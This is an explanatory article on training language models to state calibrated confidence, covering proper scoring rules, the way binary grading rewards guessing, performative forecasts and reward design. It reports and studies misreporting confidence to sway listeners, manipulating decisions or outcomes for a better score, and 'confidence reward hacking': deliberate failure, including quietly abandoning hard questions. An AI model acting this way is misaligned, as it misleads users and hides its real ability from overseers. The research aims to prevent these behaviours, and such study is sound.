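# Scoring an AI's stated probabilities versus rewarding its listener's belief

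## How confidence reports are trained and where a reward can attach

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are right, so readers need some signal of how far to trust each one. The model can give a number ("70% confident"), a phrase ("I think so, but check") or a refusal to answer. The quality of this signal depends a good deal on training, and developers have two broad ways to train it. They can score the stated confidence against the facts, as meteorologists score rain forecasts, or they can reward the effect that the answer has on its reader. The two methods give different results when the reader misreads the stated confidence or when the reward favours one conclusion over another, even though a good forecast ought to leave its reader well informed.

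### From credence to outcome

Suppose a traveller asks a model whether the last train home leaves after eleven. The model answers yes, and assigns a probability of 0.7 to that answer. This is its credence, p. The reply also expresses some degree of confidence, the report; where the report is a number, call it q. The traveller, who does not know the timetable, reads the reply and comes away with a probability of their own, the listener's belief, b. On the strength of b they either stay for dinner or leave early, and then the train runs or it doesn't. The chain is

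credence p → report q → listener's belief b → decision → outcome

and each link can slip. A model with a credence of 0.7 can state 0.95. A traveller who reads "70%" can hear "yes". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, illustrate the slippage with a toy case: the model's internal probability for its answer is 0.46, and a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95.

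Credence is hard to measure because nobody observes it directly. Steyvers and colleagues inferred it from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). For a multiple-choice question, they used the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other letters. For a short answer, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Either measure can differ from the model's actual credence.

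### Where a reward can attach

A model first learns to predict text, and developers then adjust it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, a program or a person gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model to make high-reward answers more likely. For questions with a known answer, such as mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In preference training, raters pick the better of two replies, and the model is trained to make replies of the preferred kind more likely. Raters see the text but not the model's credence, so they may reward whatever the text leads them to believe. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared public checkpoints of four small open models before and after preference training. Average confidence minus accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 0.093 higher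 afterwards, though this kind of comparison can't isolate the cause.

A reward can attach to the chain at four places:

- **The answer.** A correctness reward depends only on whether the answer is right.
- **The report.** A report score compares q with the outcome by a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected score is best when the report equals the credence. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better.
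- **The listener's belief.** An influence reward grows as b moves towards a fixed conclusion, true or false. A listener-accuracy reward scores b against the truth.
- **The listener's decision.** A listener-usefulness reward equals the payoff of whatever the listener does.

To put numbers on the traveller's stakes, let a leisurely dinner followed by the train be worth 1, a night on the platform −3, and leaving early 0. Staying is then worth b − 3(1 − b) on average, which is positive only if b is above 0.75. Suppose too that the traveller simply adopts the number that the model states. With a credence of 0.7, the model's expected rewards are these:

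| Reward | Model states 0.70 | Model states 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Report score (minus the Brier score of q) | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Influence reward (b itself, towards "yes") | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Listener-accuracy reward (minus the Brier score of b) | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Listener-usefulness reward | 0 | −0.20 |

The correctness reward is the same either way, so it gives the model no reason to state one number rather than the other. The influence reward is higher for the exaggerated number. The listener-usefulness reward penalises the exaggeration because the traveller now stays for dinner, but it doesn't distinguish between numbers up to 0.75, which would all have earned 0.

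The report score and the listener-accuracy reward agree here only because the traveller takes the chatbot's numbers at face value. If the traveller instead subtracted 0.25 from every number a chatbot states, the listener-accuracy figures would swap, while the report score would stay the same. Stating 0.95 would then produce the accurate belief, and stating 0.70 would produce one that is too low.

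### Measuring confidence

It takes many answers to show whether 70% was the right number. A speaker is well calibrated if claims given 70% are true 70% of the time, claims given 90% are true 90% of the time, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a speaker is from this. It groups answers by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size.

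Informativeness is how well the reports separate true claims from false ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Sincerity is how closely the report matches the speaker's own credence.

Four imaginary speakers each give the same twenty answers. Nine of the first ten answers are right, and five of the second ten are. The first three speakers have credences of 0.9 for the first ten and 0.5 for the second ten. The fourth has inflated credences of 1.0 and 0.8.

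| Speaker | Reports (first ten / second ten) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Average gap between report and credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Exaggerating | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Sincere but overconfident | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0 |

The flat speaker is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. The exaggerating speaker is poorly calibrated but still ranks the answers in the right order. The last two speakers match on every measure that uses only reports and outcomes, although one misreports its credence and the other doesn't, so telling them apart requires an independent measure of credence.

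In real models, too, one confidence measure can be better calibrated but less informative than another. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured one model's confidence in several ways on questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 but a poor ECE of 0.36. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations cut the ECE to 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55.

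The timing of the confidence measurement also matters. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the token-level confidence of a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Before the model began to reason, AUROC averaged 0.32, which means that confidence tended to be higher on the problems it went on to fail. But when confidence was measured over the finished reasoning, restricting a majority vote to the most confident tenth of sampled solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%.

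Average confidence can also hide differences between easy and hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for numerical confidence on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% on average and were right 79% of the time. But on the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, stated confidence averaged 34.2% against a true probability of 9.6%, while on easy tests the models tended to be underconfident.

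A low ECE does not guarantee good answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has an ECE of zero. A model can also have the worst possible ECE while always being right, if it always reports 0% confidence.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

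If training rewards only the correctness of the answer, the model's stated confidence can become inaccurate, and experiments have found overconfidence in models trained this way. *CalibraRL* (2026) points out that such a reward gives a hesitant mistake the same score as a confident one.

The usual grading favors guessing over saying "I don't know". A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, so guessing beats abstaining even when p is 0.02. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. They published the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and use it to explain why models still produce confident falsehoods despite many known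 remedies. Developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, so a remedy that replaces lucky guesses with abstentions appears to make the model worse.

The effect appears in two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores about −56 per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

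Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. Benchmark scoring is a bit better in late 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, whose net score deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. However, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, avoiding wrong answers on that benchmark counts for 5% of its overall index and plain accuracy on it for 10%, and pass-or-fail grading dominates much of the rest.

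Kalai and colleagues propose stating the stakes in the question itself. The prompt names a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, the traveller's own stakes, and a model with a credence of 0.7 should abstain, since answering is worth −0.2. With t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point and answering is worth 0.4. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in examinations. What the proposal adds is disclosure: a mistaken acronym costs less than a mistaken load limit for a lift, and a model that sees no stated penalty has to guess which kind of case it is in.

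One test of how the change would alter developers' incentives applied a simple safeguard to four frontier models from around the end of 2025. The model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer watching a leaderboard would drop it. When the prompt stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models followed the same pattern. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

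So stating the rule corrects the incentive but does not by itself get a model to follow it. Moon's results on small open models are starker. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line to the prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain this, because the threshold still barely affected their choices when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

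In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the rule, drawing a random threshold t for each training question and stating it in the prompt. The model's refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

Another limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that the scheme recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and has no place for "I would guess". The traveller learns only which side of t the credence fell on, so a second traveller with different stakes would have to ask again.

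Wu and colleagues' next design removes that restriction. The model states a number q with every answer, and the threshold comes in afterwards, counting the answer as an abstention if q is below t. They then average the threshold reward, rescaled to a fixed range, over all values of t. If every threshold is equally likely, the average is

1[right] − (q − 1[right])²

where 1[right] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the correctness reward. The second is a Brier score on the stated number, so part of the reward now attaches to the report itself.

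## Why a proper scoring rule makes the true credence the best report

A scoring rule is proper if a speaker with credence p can't improve its expected score by stating anything other than p. It is strictly proper if stating anything else lowers that score. Strictness matters because, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a rule that pays a forecaster five dollars whatever happens is also proper. Under that rule, the forecaster earns the same amount by lying as by being honest.

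### The Brier score and two others

With probability p the claim is true, and the speaker's Brier loss is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is false, and the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the claim and stays the same whatever the speaker states. The term (q − p)² is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

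For the traveller's train, p is 0.7. A report of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the train runs and 0.81 if it doesn't, which averages 0.25. A report of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 or 0.49, which averages 0.21. The exaggerated report gets the better score seven times out of ten, but its larger losses the other three times outweigh that advantage. A report of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 either way. Small misreports add little to the expected loss. Stating 0.75 adds only 0.0025, so even a small competing incentive can shift the report.

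The logarithmic score gives a loss of −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. The slope of the expected loss is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so this score is also strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that language models already learn to predict text by minimising this loss. But those predictions are probabilities for the next token, which needn't match the confidence the model states in words.

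A simpler idea is to charge the plain distance between the report and the outcome: 1 − q if the claim is true and q if it is false. The expected loss is then p + (1 − 2p)q, a straight line in q. When p is above 0.5 the line slopes down all the way to q = 1, and when p is below 0.5 the best report is 0. A model trained on this linear score would do best to state 100% for every answer it thought more likely right than wrong. These are the expected losses at p = 0.7:

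| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

### The whole family of proper scores

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and a theorem about convex curves describes them all. Scores here are rewards, so higher is better. For any fixed report, such as 0.7, the expected score plotted against the speaker's credence p is a straight line, because it is an average of two fixed scores with weights p and 1 − p. The upper edge of the lines for all possible reports, G(p), is the best expected score that a speaker with credence p can get. An upper edge of straight lines is always convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. The rule is proper when the line for each report q touches this edge at credence q.

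The construction also runs backwards, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains it with a picture. Start from any convex curve G and draw its tangent at the report q. Pay the speaker the height of the tangent at 1 if the claim is true, and its height at 0 if the claim is false:

S(q, true) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, false) = G(q) − qG′(q)

For the Brier score the curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p). At 0.7 its height is −0.21 and its slope is 0.4, so the tangent reaches −0.09 at 1 and −0.49 at 0, which are the negatives of the two Brier losses given earlier. If a speaker's credence is 0.9 but they report 0.7, their expected score is the tangent's height at 0.9, which is −0.13. If they report 0.9, it is the curve's height there, −0.09. Tangents to a convex curve never rise above it, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. If the curve also has no straight stretches,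 each tangent touches it only once and the score is strictly proper. For the linear score the upper edge is a V with its point at 0.5, and the line for a report of 0.7 touches the V only at that point rather than at 0.7, so a speaker whose credence is 0.7 can expect a higher score from a different report.

McCarthy stated a version of this theorem in 1956 and Savage developed it in 1971, both for a limited range of forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery proved it for almost any kind of forecast in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007).

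### A score as a sum over decisions

We have yet to explain why a proper score should be good for the person who hears the report. Some listeners, like the traveller, should act on a claim only if its probability p exceeds a threshold t. We can represent their stakes as a loss of t for acting on a false claim and 1 − t for failing to act on a true one, so the expected loss is t − p greater for acting than for not acting.

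Now imagine one listener for every threshold between 0 and 1, each of whom acts if the stated number q is above their own threshold. If the claim is true, the listeners with thresholds above q wrongly hold back, and their charges add up to

∫ (1 − t) dt from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2

If the claim is false, the listeners with thresholds below q wrongly act, and their charges add up to

∫ t dt from 0 to q = q²/2

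Either way the total is half the Brier loss. Wu and colleagues' averaged threshold reward produced a Brier term for the same reason.

Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score is a sum of this kind with its own weights on the thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Gneiting and Raftery add that the score is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds has some weight.

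In this sum, a speaker who states 0.9 with a credence of 0.7 changes the decisions only of listeners whose thresholds lie between those numbers. Each of them now acts when they shouldn't, with an average loss of t − 0.7, where t is the listener's threshold. Over the whole range these losses add up to 0.02, half of the Brier score's 0.04 penalty for the misreport. The traveller, whose threshold is 0.75, loses 0.05 on this scale. The traveller's actual stakes are four times as large, which gives the loss of 0.20 in the earlier table.

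The report that the score rewards therefore also serves a listener who takes the number literally, whatever the listener's stakes. The choice of score still matters when the speaker's credences are imperfect. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that different proper scores often rank the same forecasters differently, which makes sense if each score weights decisions differently. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) accordingly bases its measures for medical classifiers on how serious the resulting errors are.

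All of this assumes that the speaker gains only from the score, that someone grades the outcome correctly, and that the report has no effect on the outcome. Any of these assumptions can fail when the speaker is a language model.

### Gains from outside the score

Suppose the restaurant pays the chatbot's developer for referrals, and the model's reward includes an extra 0.1 whenever the traveller stays for dinner. If the model's credence is 0.7, reporting it honestly sends the traveller home early. Reporting 0.76 instead gets the traveller to stay, which adds 0.1 to the reward and only 0.0036 to the expected Brier loss.

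*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies forecasters with this kind of interest in the listener's decision. Chen and colleagues describe its remedy as a compensation rule. When the listener takes an action the forecaster likes less, the listener pays the forecaster whatever it loses as a result. The forecaster then no longer cares which action follows, so only the score influences its report. To set the payment, the listener has to know roughly what the forecaster stands to lose.

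The incentive can also change if the speaker's benefit isn't proportional to the score. A human forecaster who dislikes risk values a payment of 100 at less than twice a payment of 50. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) finds that, for yes-or-no events, a rule elicits honest reports from such a forecaster exactly when the utilities of the payments form a proper score.

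A common training algorithm also transforms rewards, with worse results. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the replies to a forecasting question, all scored against the same outcome, state probabilities close to 0.7. If the event happens, raising the number by 0.01 improves the Brier score by about 0.006. If it doesn't happen, the same change worsens the score by about 0.014. At a true probability of 0.7 the two effects cancel, since 0.7 × 0.006 equals 0.3 × 0.014, and the number stays where it is. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two effects the same size. The upward push then outweighs the downward push by 0.7 to 0.3, so training raises the number, just as the linear score would.

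*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identified this bias for the logarithmic score and found that the estimates were approximately unbiased without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to forecast events under the Brier and logarithmic scores, with and without the division. With the division, both scores steadily worsened during training, including the one used as the reward. The model picked the right outcome about as often in either case, but the division made its stated probabilities too extreme, which mainly harmed calibration. Developers who adopt a proper score therefore also need to check how the training algorithm uses it.

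### Errors in grading

If the grader makes mistakes, the best report under a proper score is the probability that the grader will mark the claim true. If the grader reverses one verdict in ten at random, the best report is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for a credence of 0.7 and 0.892 for a credence of 0.99, so the understatement grows with confidence.

The logarithmic score is especially sensitive to wrong labels, since a single one can give a confident and correct report a huge loss. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) works through a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction η of the labels are wrong. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an average loss of 1/2 + η, and one who never states a probability very close to 0 or 1 can do better.

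If the error rate is known, the score can be corrected. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) constructs scores that use the noisy label but have the same incentives, on average, as a strictly proper score on the true one. For a grader that reverses a fraction e of its verdicts, with e below one half, one such score is

[(1 − e) × (score if the verdict is right) − e × (score if the verdict is wrong)] / (1 − 2e)

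On average, the subtracted term cancels what the wrong labels add to the score. But a correction with a fixed error rate e fails if graders are more likely to pass a false answer when it is stated confidently, because the error rate then depends on the report.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

No chatbot can change the answer to the traveller's question, but many forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a public prediction that a bank will fail can start a run on it. Researchers call such predictions performative. McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that predictions don't affect outcomes, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

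Suppose a model publishes the probability q that a new late-night train will survive its trial year. A favourable forecast encourages people to buy season tickets, so the true chance of survival rises with the forecast:

f(q) = 0.7 + 0.25(q − 0.7)

The only honest forecast is 0.7, because if the model states 0.7, the chance is 0.7. Its expected Brier loss is then 0.21. If it states 0.8, the chance rises only to 0.725, so the forecast is wrong by 0.075. But the expected loss falls to 0.075² + 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.205, the lowest of any report. The loss falls because the term p(1 − p), which the model couldn't influence before, now depends on the report and shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. If the honest forecast were 0.3, the best-scoring report would be 0.2, and the model would lower its expected loss by making the train's failure more likely.

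Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scores can reward this kind of manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues later found that for any strictly proper score, there are environments like the railway's, where one honest forecast exists but some other report scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, except possibly at 0 or 1.

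They also showed that, for the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the report differs from the true chance by at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 0.5. In the railway example this bound is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the gap above. With two outcomes, a suitable proper score can make the gap as small as one likes, but the stakes then vary enormously with the probability, and a model trained this way might forecast far worse near 1/2 than near 2/3. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small gap. In their simulations of 948 random environments with five outcomes each, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

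Even an honest forecaster can face a choice between several accurate forecasts. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate once published. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at 10% and 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. The two more certain forecasts therefore score better than the third, but they score the same as each other, even though the bank probably survives under one and probably fails under the other.

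How much this matters for language models depends on how they are trained. The incentive arises when training compares reports along with the outcomes each would cause. If training instead holds the outcomes fixed while it adjusts the report, then repeats this with new outcomes, it settles on honest forecasts under suitable conditions. Training on past events holds the outcomes fixed. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a model might still come to exploit its influence. For example, the model might search for the prediction with the highest expected score, or it might learn from historical data to pursue a high score and continue doing so once its predictions affect events.

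### Forecasts that guide a decision

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. If officials respond to any forecast of a likely epidemic with measures that prevent it, and do nothing otherwise, any probability they hear will be wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts can solve this problem. Such a forecast gives the probability of an epidemic with the measures and the probability without them, and both can be correct if the forecast affects the epidemic only through the officials' choice.

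But conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to manipulate decisions, which Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. Suppose a decision maker has two options, A with a 50% chance of success and B with a 25% chance, and picks whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks A, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports B accurately but claims that A has a 20% chance, the decision maker picks B, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast for A is never scored, because A is never tried. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

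Chen and colleagues found that the decision maker can restore honesty by choosing at random, giving every option some chance, and dividing the score by the probability of the option taken. An option with a 10% chance of selection then counts ten times as much when it is chosen, so each forecast contributes its full score on average, however the forecaster shifts the odds. In the example, claiming 20% for A always adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected loss and gains the forecaster nothing. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who marks one randomly chosen question per exam and weights it by how unlikely it was to be picked. But the decision maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad option, and that in machine learning very small probabilities require very large amounts of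 training data.

Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters and rewards each one with its score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable option, because doing so raises the others' scores by the same amount. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate, and models that had already learned to do so stopped. The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

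Another approach is to remove the p(1 − p) term, which makes predictable outcomes attractive. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate this term and subtract it, so that on average only the penalty for misreporting remains. Their method needs at least two observed outcomes for each option that comes up under the same forecast, so it can't be used for one-off decisions.

The decision maker can also reward the forecaster in proportion to how well the decision turns out, so that the report is scored on its usefulness to the listener. This gives the forecaster a reason to get the best option chosen, but not to report accurate numbers. Claiming 90% for A earns as much as claiming 50%, since A is chosen either way. To make the forecast for the chosen option accurate too, Boeken and colleagues add a strictly proper score that is smaller than the difference in value between any two options. In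 the example the options differ by 0.25, so a Brier term worth at most 0.2 rewards an accurate number for A without making it worthwhile to steer the decision to B. This method requires the decision maker to assign a value to every outcome in advance and to know how much the options differ in value.

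## Training models to give an answer with a scored confidence

A forecaster who influences a decision can improve their Brier score by steering towards the option with the most predictable outcome. A language model can do something similar whenever it answers a question, because it chooses both the answer and its stated confidence. It could get a good Brier score by giving an absurd answer with confidence near zero, since the answer is almost certain to be wrong.

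### Why confidence can't be the only thing scored

Suppose the traveller asks when the last train leaves, and the model's best answer is 23:10, with a credence of 0.7. If the training reward is only minus the Brier score, giving this answer with 70% confidence earns −0.21 on average. The model can do better by replying "half past ninety" with 0% confidence. The grader marks the answer wrong, so the stated confidence matches the outcome exactly and the reward is 0, the highest possible. Replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns the same if the grader counts it as wrong.

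The Brier score is still proper here, since the model's credence in whatever answer it gives is still its best report. But the model has no reason to give a good answer. The obvious repair is to put the correctness reward back:

1[right] − k(q − 1[right])²

The weight k sets how much calibration counts relative to correctness. An honest report has an average Brier loss of p(1 − p), so a model that reports honestly can expect

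p − kp(1 − p)

When k is 1, this simplifies to p². A more probable answer always earns more, so the model does best to give its likeliest answer and state its true credence. When k is 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 1/2. The absurd answer still earns 0, so the model does best to fail on purpose whenever its best answer is more likely wrong than right. For any k above 1, the model does best to fail on purpose when its credence is below 1 − 1/k. A developer who cared a lot about calibration and set k to 4 would be training the model to answer absurdly whenever it was less than 75% sure of its best answer.

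These are the expected rewards for giving the best available answer with an honest number:

| Credence in best answer | Brier score alone | Correctness with Brier, k = 1 | Correctness with Brier, k = 2 | Correctness with logarithmic score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
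| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Wherever an entry is negative, failing deliberately gets the model more reward. With the logarithmic score at full weight, this happens at every credence p below about 0.65. A smaller weight lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the expected logarithmic loss becomes so many times larger than p as p approaches 0 that it eventually outweighs any reward for correctness. Developers who use this score therefore have to forbid stated confidences too close to 0.

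### A test for any reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out exactly which rewards prevent it. They consider any scheme that gives a reward of f(q) for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) for a wrong one. They want f to rise with q and g to fall. They also want a model whose answer has probability p of being right to get its highest expected reward by reporting q = p. Finally, they want that expected reward, pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), to rise with p, so that the model always gains by giving an answer that is more likely to be right.

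It turns out that the last requirement is easy to check. If the honest number is the best report, a tiny change in the number has no effect on the expected reward:

pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0

So when p rises slightly, the model gains only because it receives f more often and g less often. The slope of the best expected reward is therefore f(p) − g(p), so the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the reward for a wrong one at every level of confidence. Since f rises and g falls as p increases, the gap is smallest at p = 0, and checking that f(0) ≥ g(0) is enough. For the Brier combination, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, which again gives k ≤ 1.

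Damani and colleagues had already proved the case k = 1, along with a version for any bounded proper score paired with a large enough correctness reward. Tan and colleagues' result also covers schemes in which the bonus for being right depends on the stated confidence. They prove that every safe scheme is a weighted average of the threshold rewards proposed by Kalai and colleagues, plus a constant for each outcome that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. The averaging that gave Wu and colleagues a Brier term is a special case of this result.

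### Do models learn to fail on purpose?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with each kind of reward, using a version of GRPO without the standard-deviation step that distorts proper scores. Two of their question sets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA contains questions about supplied source texts, and a modified version leaves out two of those texts at random, which makes some questions nearly unanswerable. The accuracy figures below are percentages, given separately for easy, medium and hard questions where the set divides them that way.

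| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 | 66 |
| Brier or logarithmic score only | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Correctness with logarithmic score, k = 1 | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 65 |
| Correctness with Brier, k = 2 | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 65 |
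| Correctness with Brier, k = 1 | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 | 65 |

When the reward scored only confidence, the model stopped answering any questions correctly. When k was 2, the result depended on the dataset. On DeepMath-103K, where the model could solve only about half of even the easy problems, accuracy fell to zero. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up more often on those. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

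Tan and colleagues worry more about the selective version than the total collapse, because a developer might miss it. Average accuracy can still rise during training while the model learns to abandon the hard questions.

The incentive doesn't always change the model's behavior, though. On BigMath's hard problems the model was right only about a third of the time, so with k = 2 it should have given up on most of them, yet its accuracy barely changed. Tan and colleagues leave open when the incentive takes effect. A reward can also pass their safety test and still train a model poorly. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores passes, but the model trained with it got only 33% of the easy DeepMath problems right, against 53% with the correctness reward. A weak incentive to attempt hard problems may have contributed, since an answer with a credence of 0.3 is worth 0.05 under the hybrid, compared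 with 0.09 under the Brier combination and 0.3 under the correctness reward.

The logarithmic score can also be made safe in practice by reducing k to about 0.19. Failing deliberately then earns a model more reward only when its credence is below about 1.3%, and accuracy on all four question sets stayed close to that of models trained with the correctness reward.

It is debatable whether "Unknown" with 0% confidence is a bad reply. A traveller would prefer it to a confident guess, and the threshold rewards were designed to produce abstentions. But the cut-off here is a side effect of the value of k, and nobody chose it to reflect what the traveller has at stake. A model that stops attempting hard problems also stops learning to solve them. Tan and colleagues point out that graders have not yet settled what they want when a question lacks the necessary information. The model could report "not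 enough information" with full confidence, or it could speculate and give a confidence close to 0.

Safe schemes also differ in the mistakes they encourage. All of them make the honest number the best report, but some penalise a number that is 0.1 too low more than one that is 0.1 too high, and others do the reverse. A model that can't estimate its credence exactly will tend to err in the direction that is penalised less. Tan and colleagues ranked eight schemes by this asymmetry and found that the trained models' average overconfidence mostly followed the ranking. The Brier combination penalises both directions equally.

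### Scoring the answer and the number together

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the Brier combination with k = 1. The model reasons about the problem, gives an answer, writes an analysis of its uncertainty, and then states its confidence as a number. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. They trained a second copy on correctness alone.

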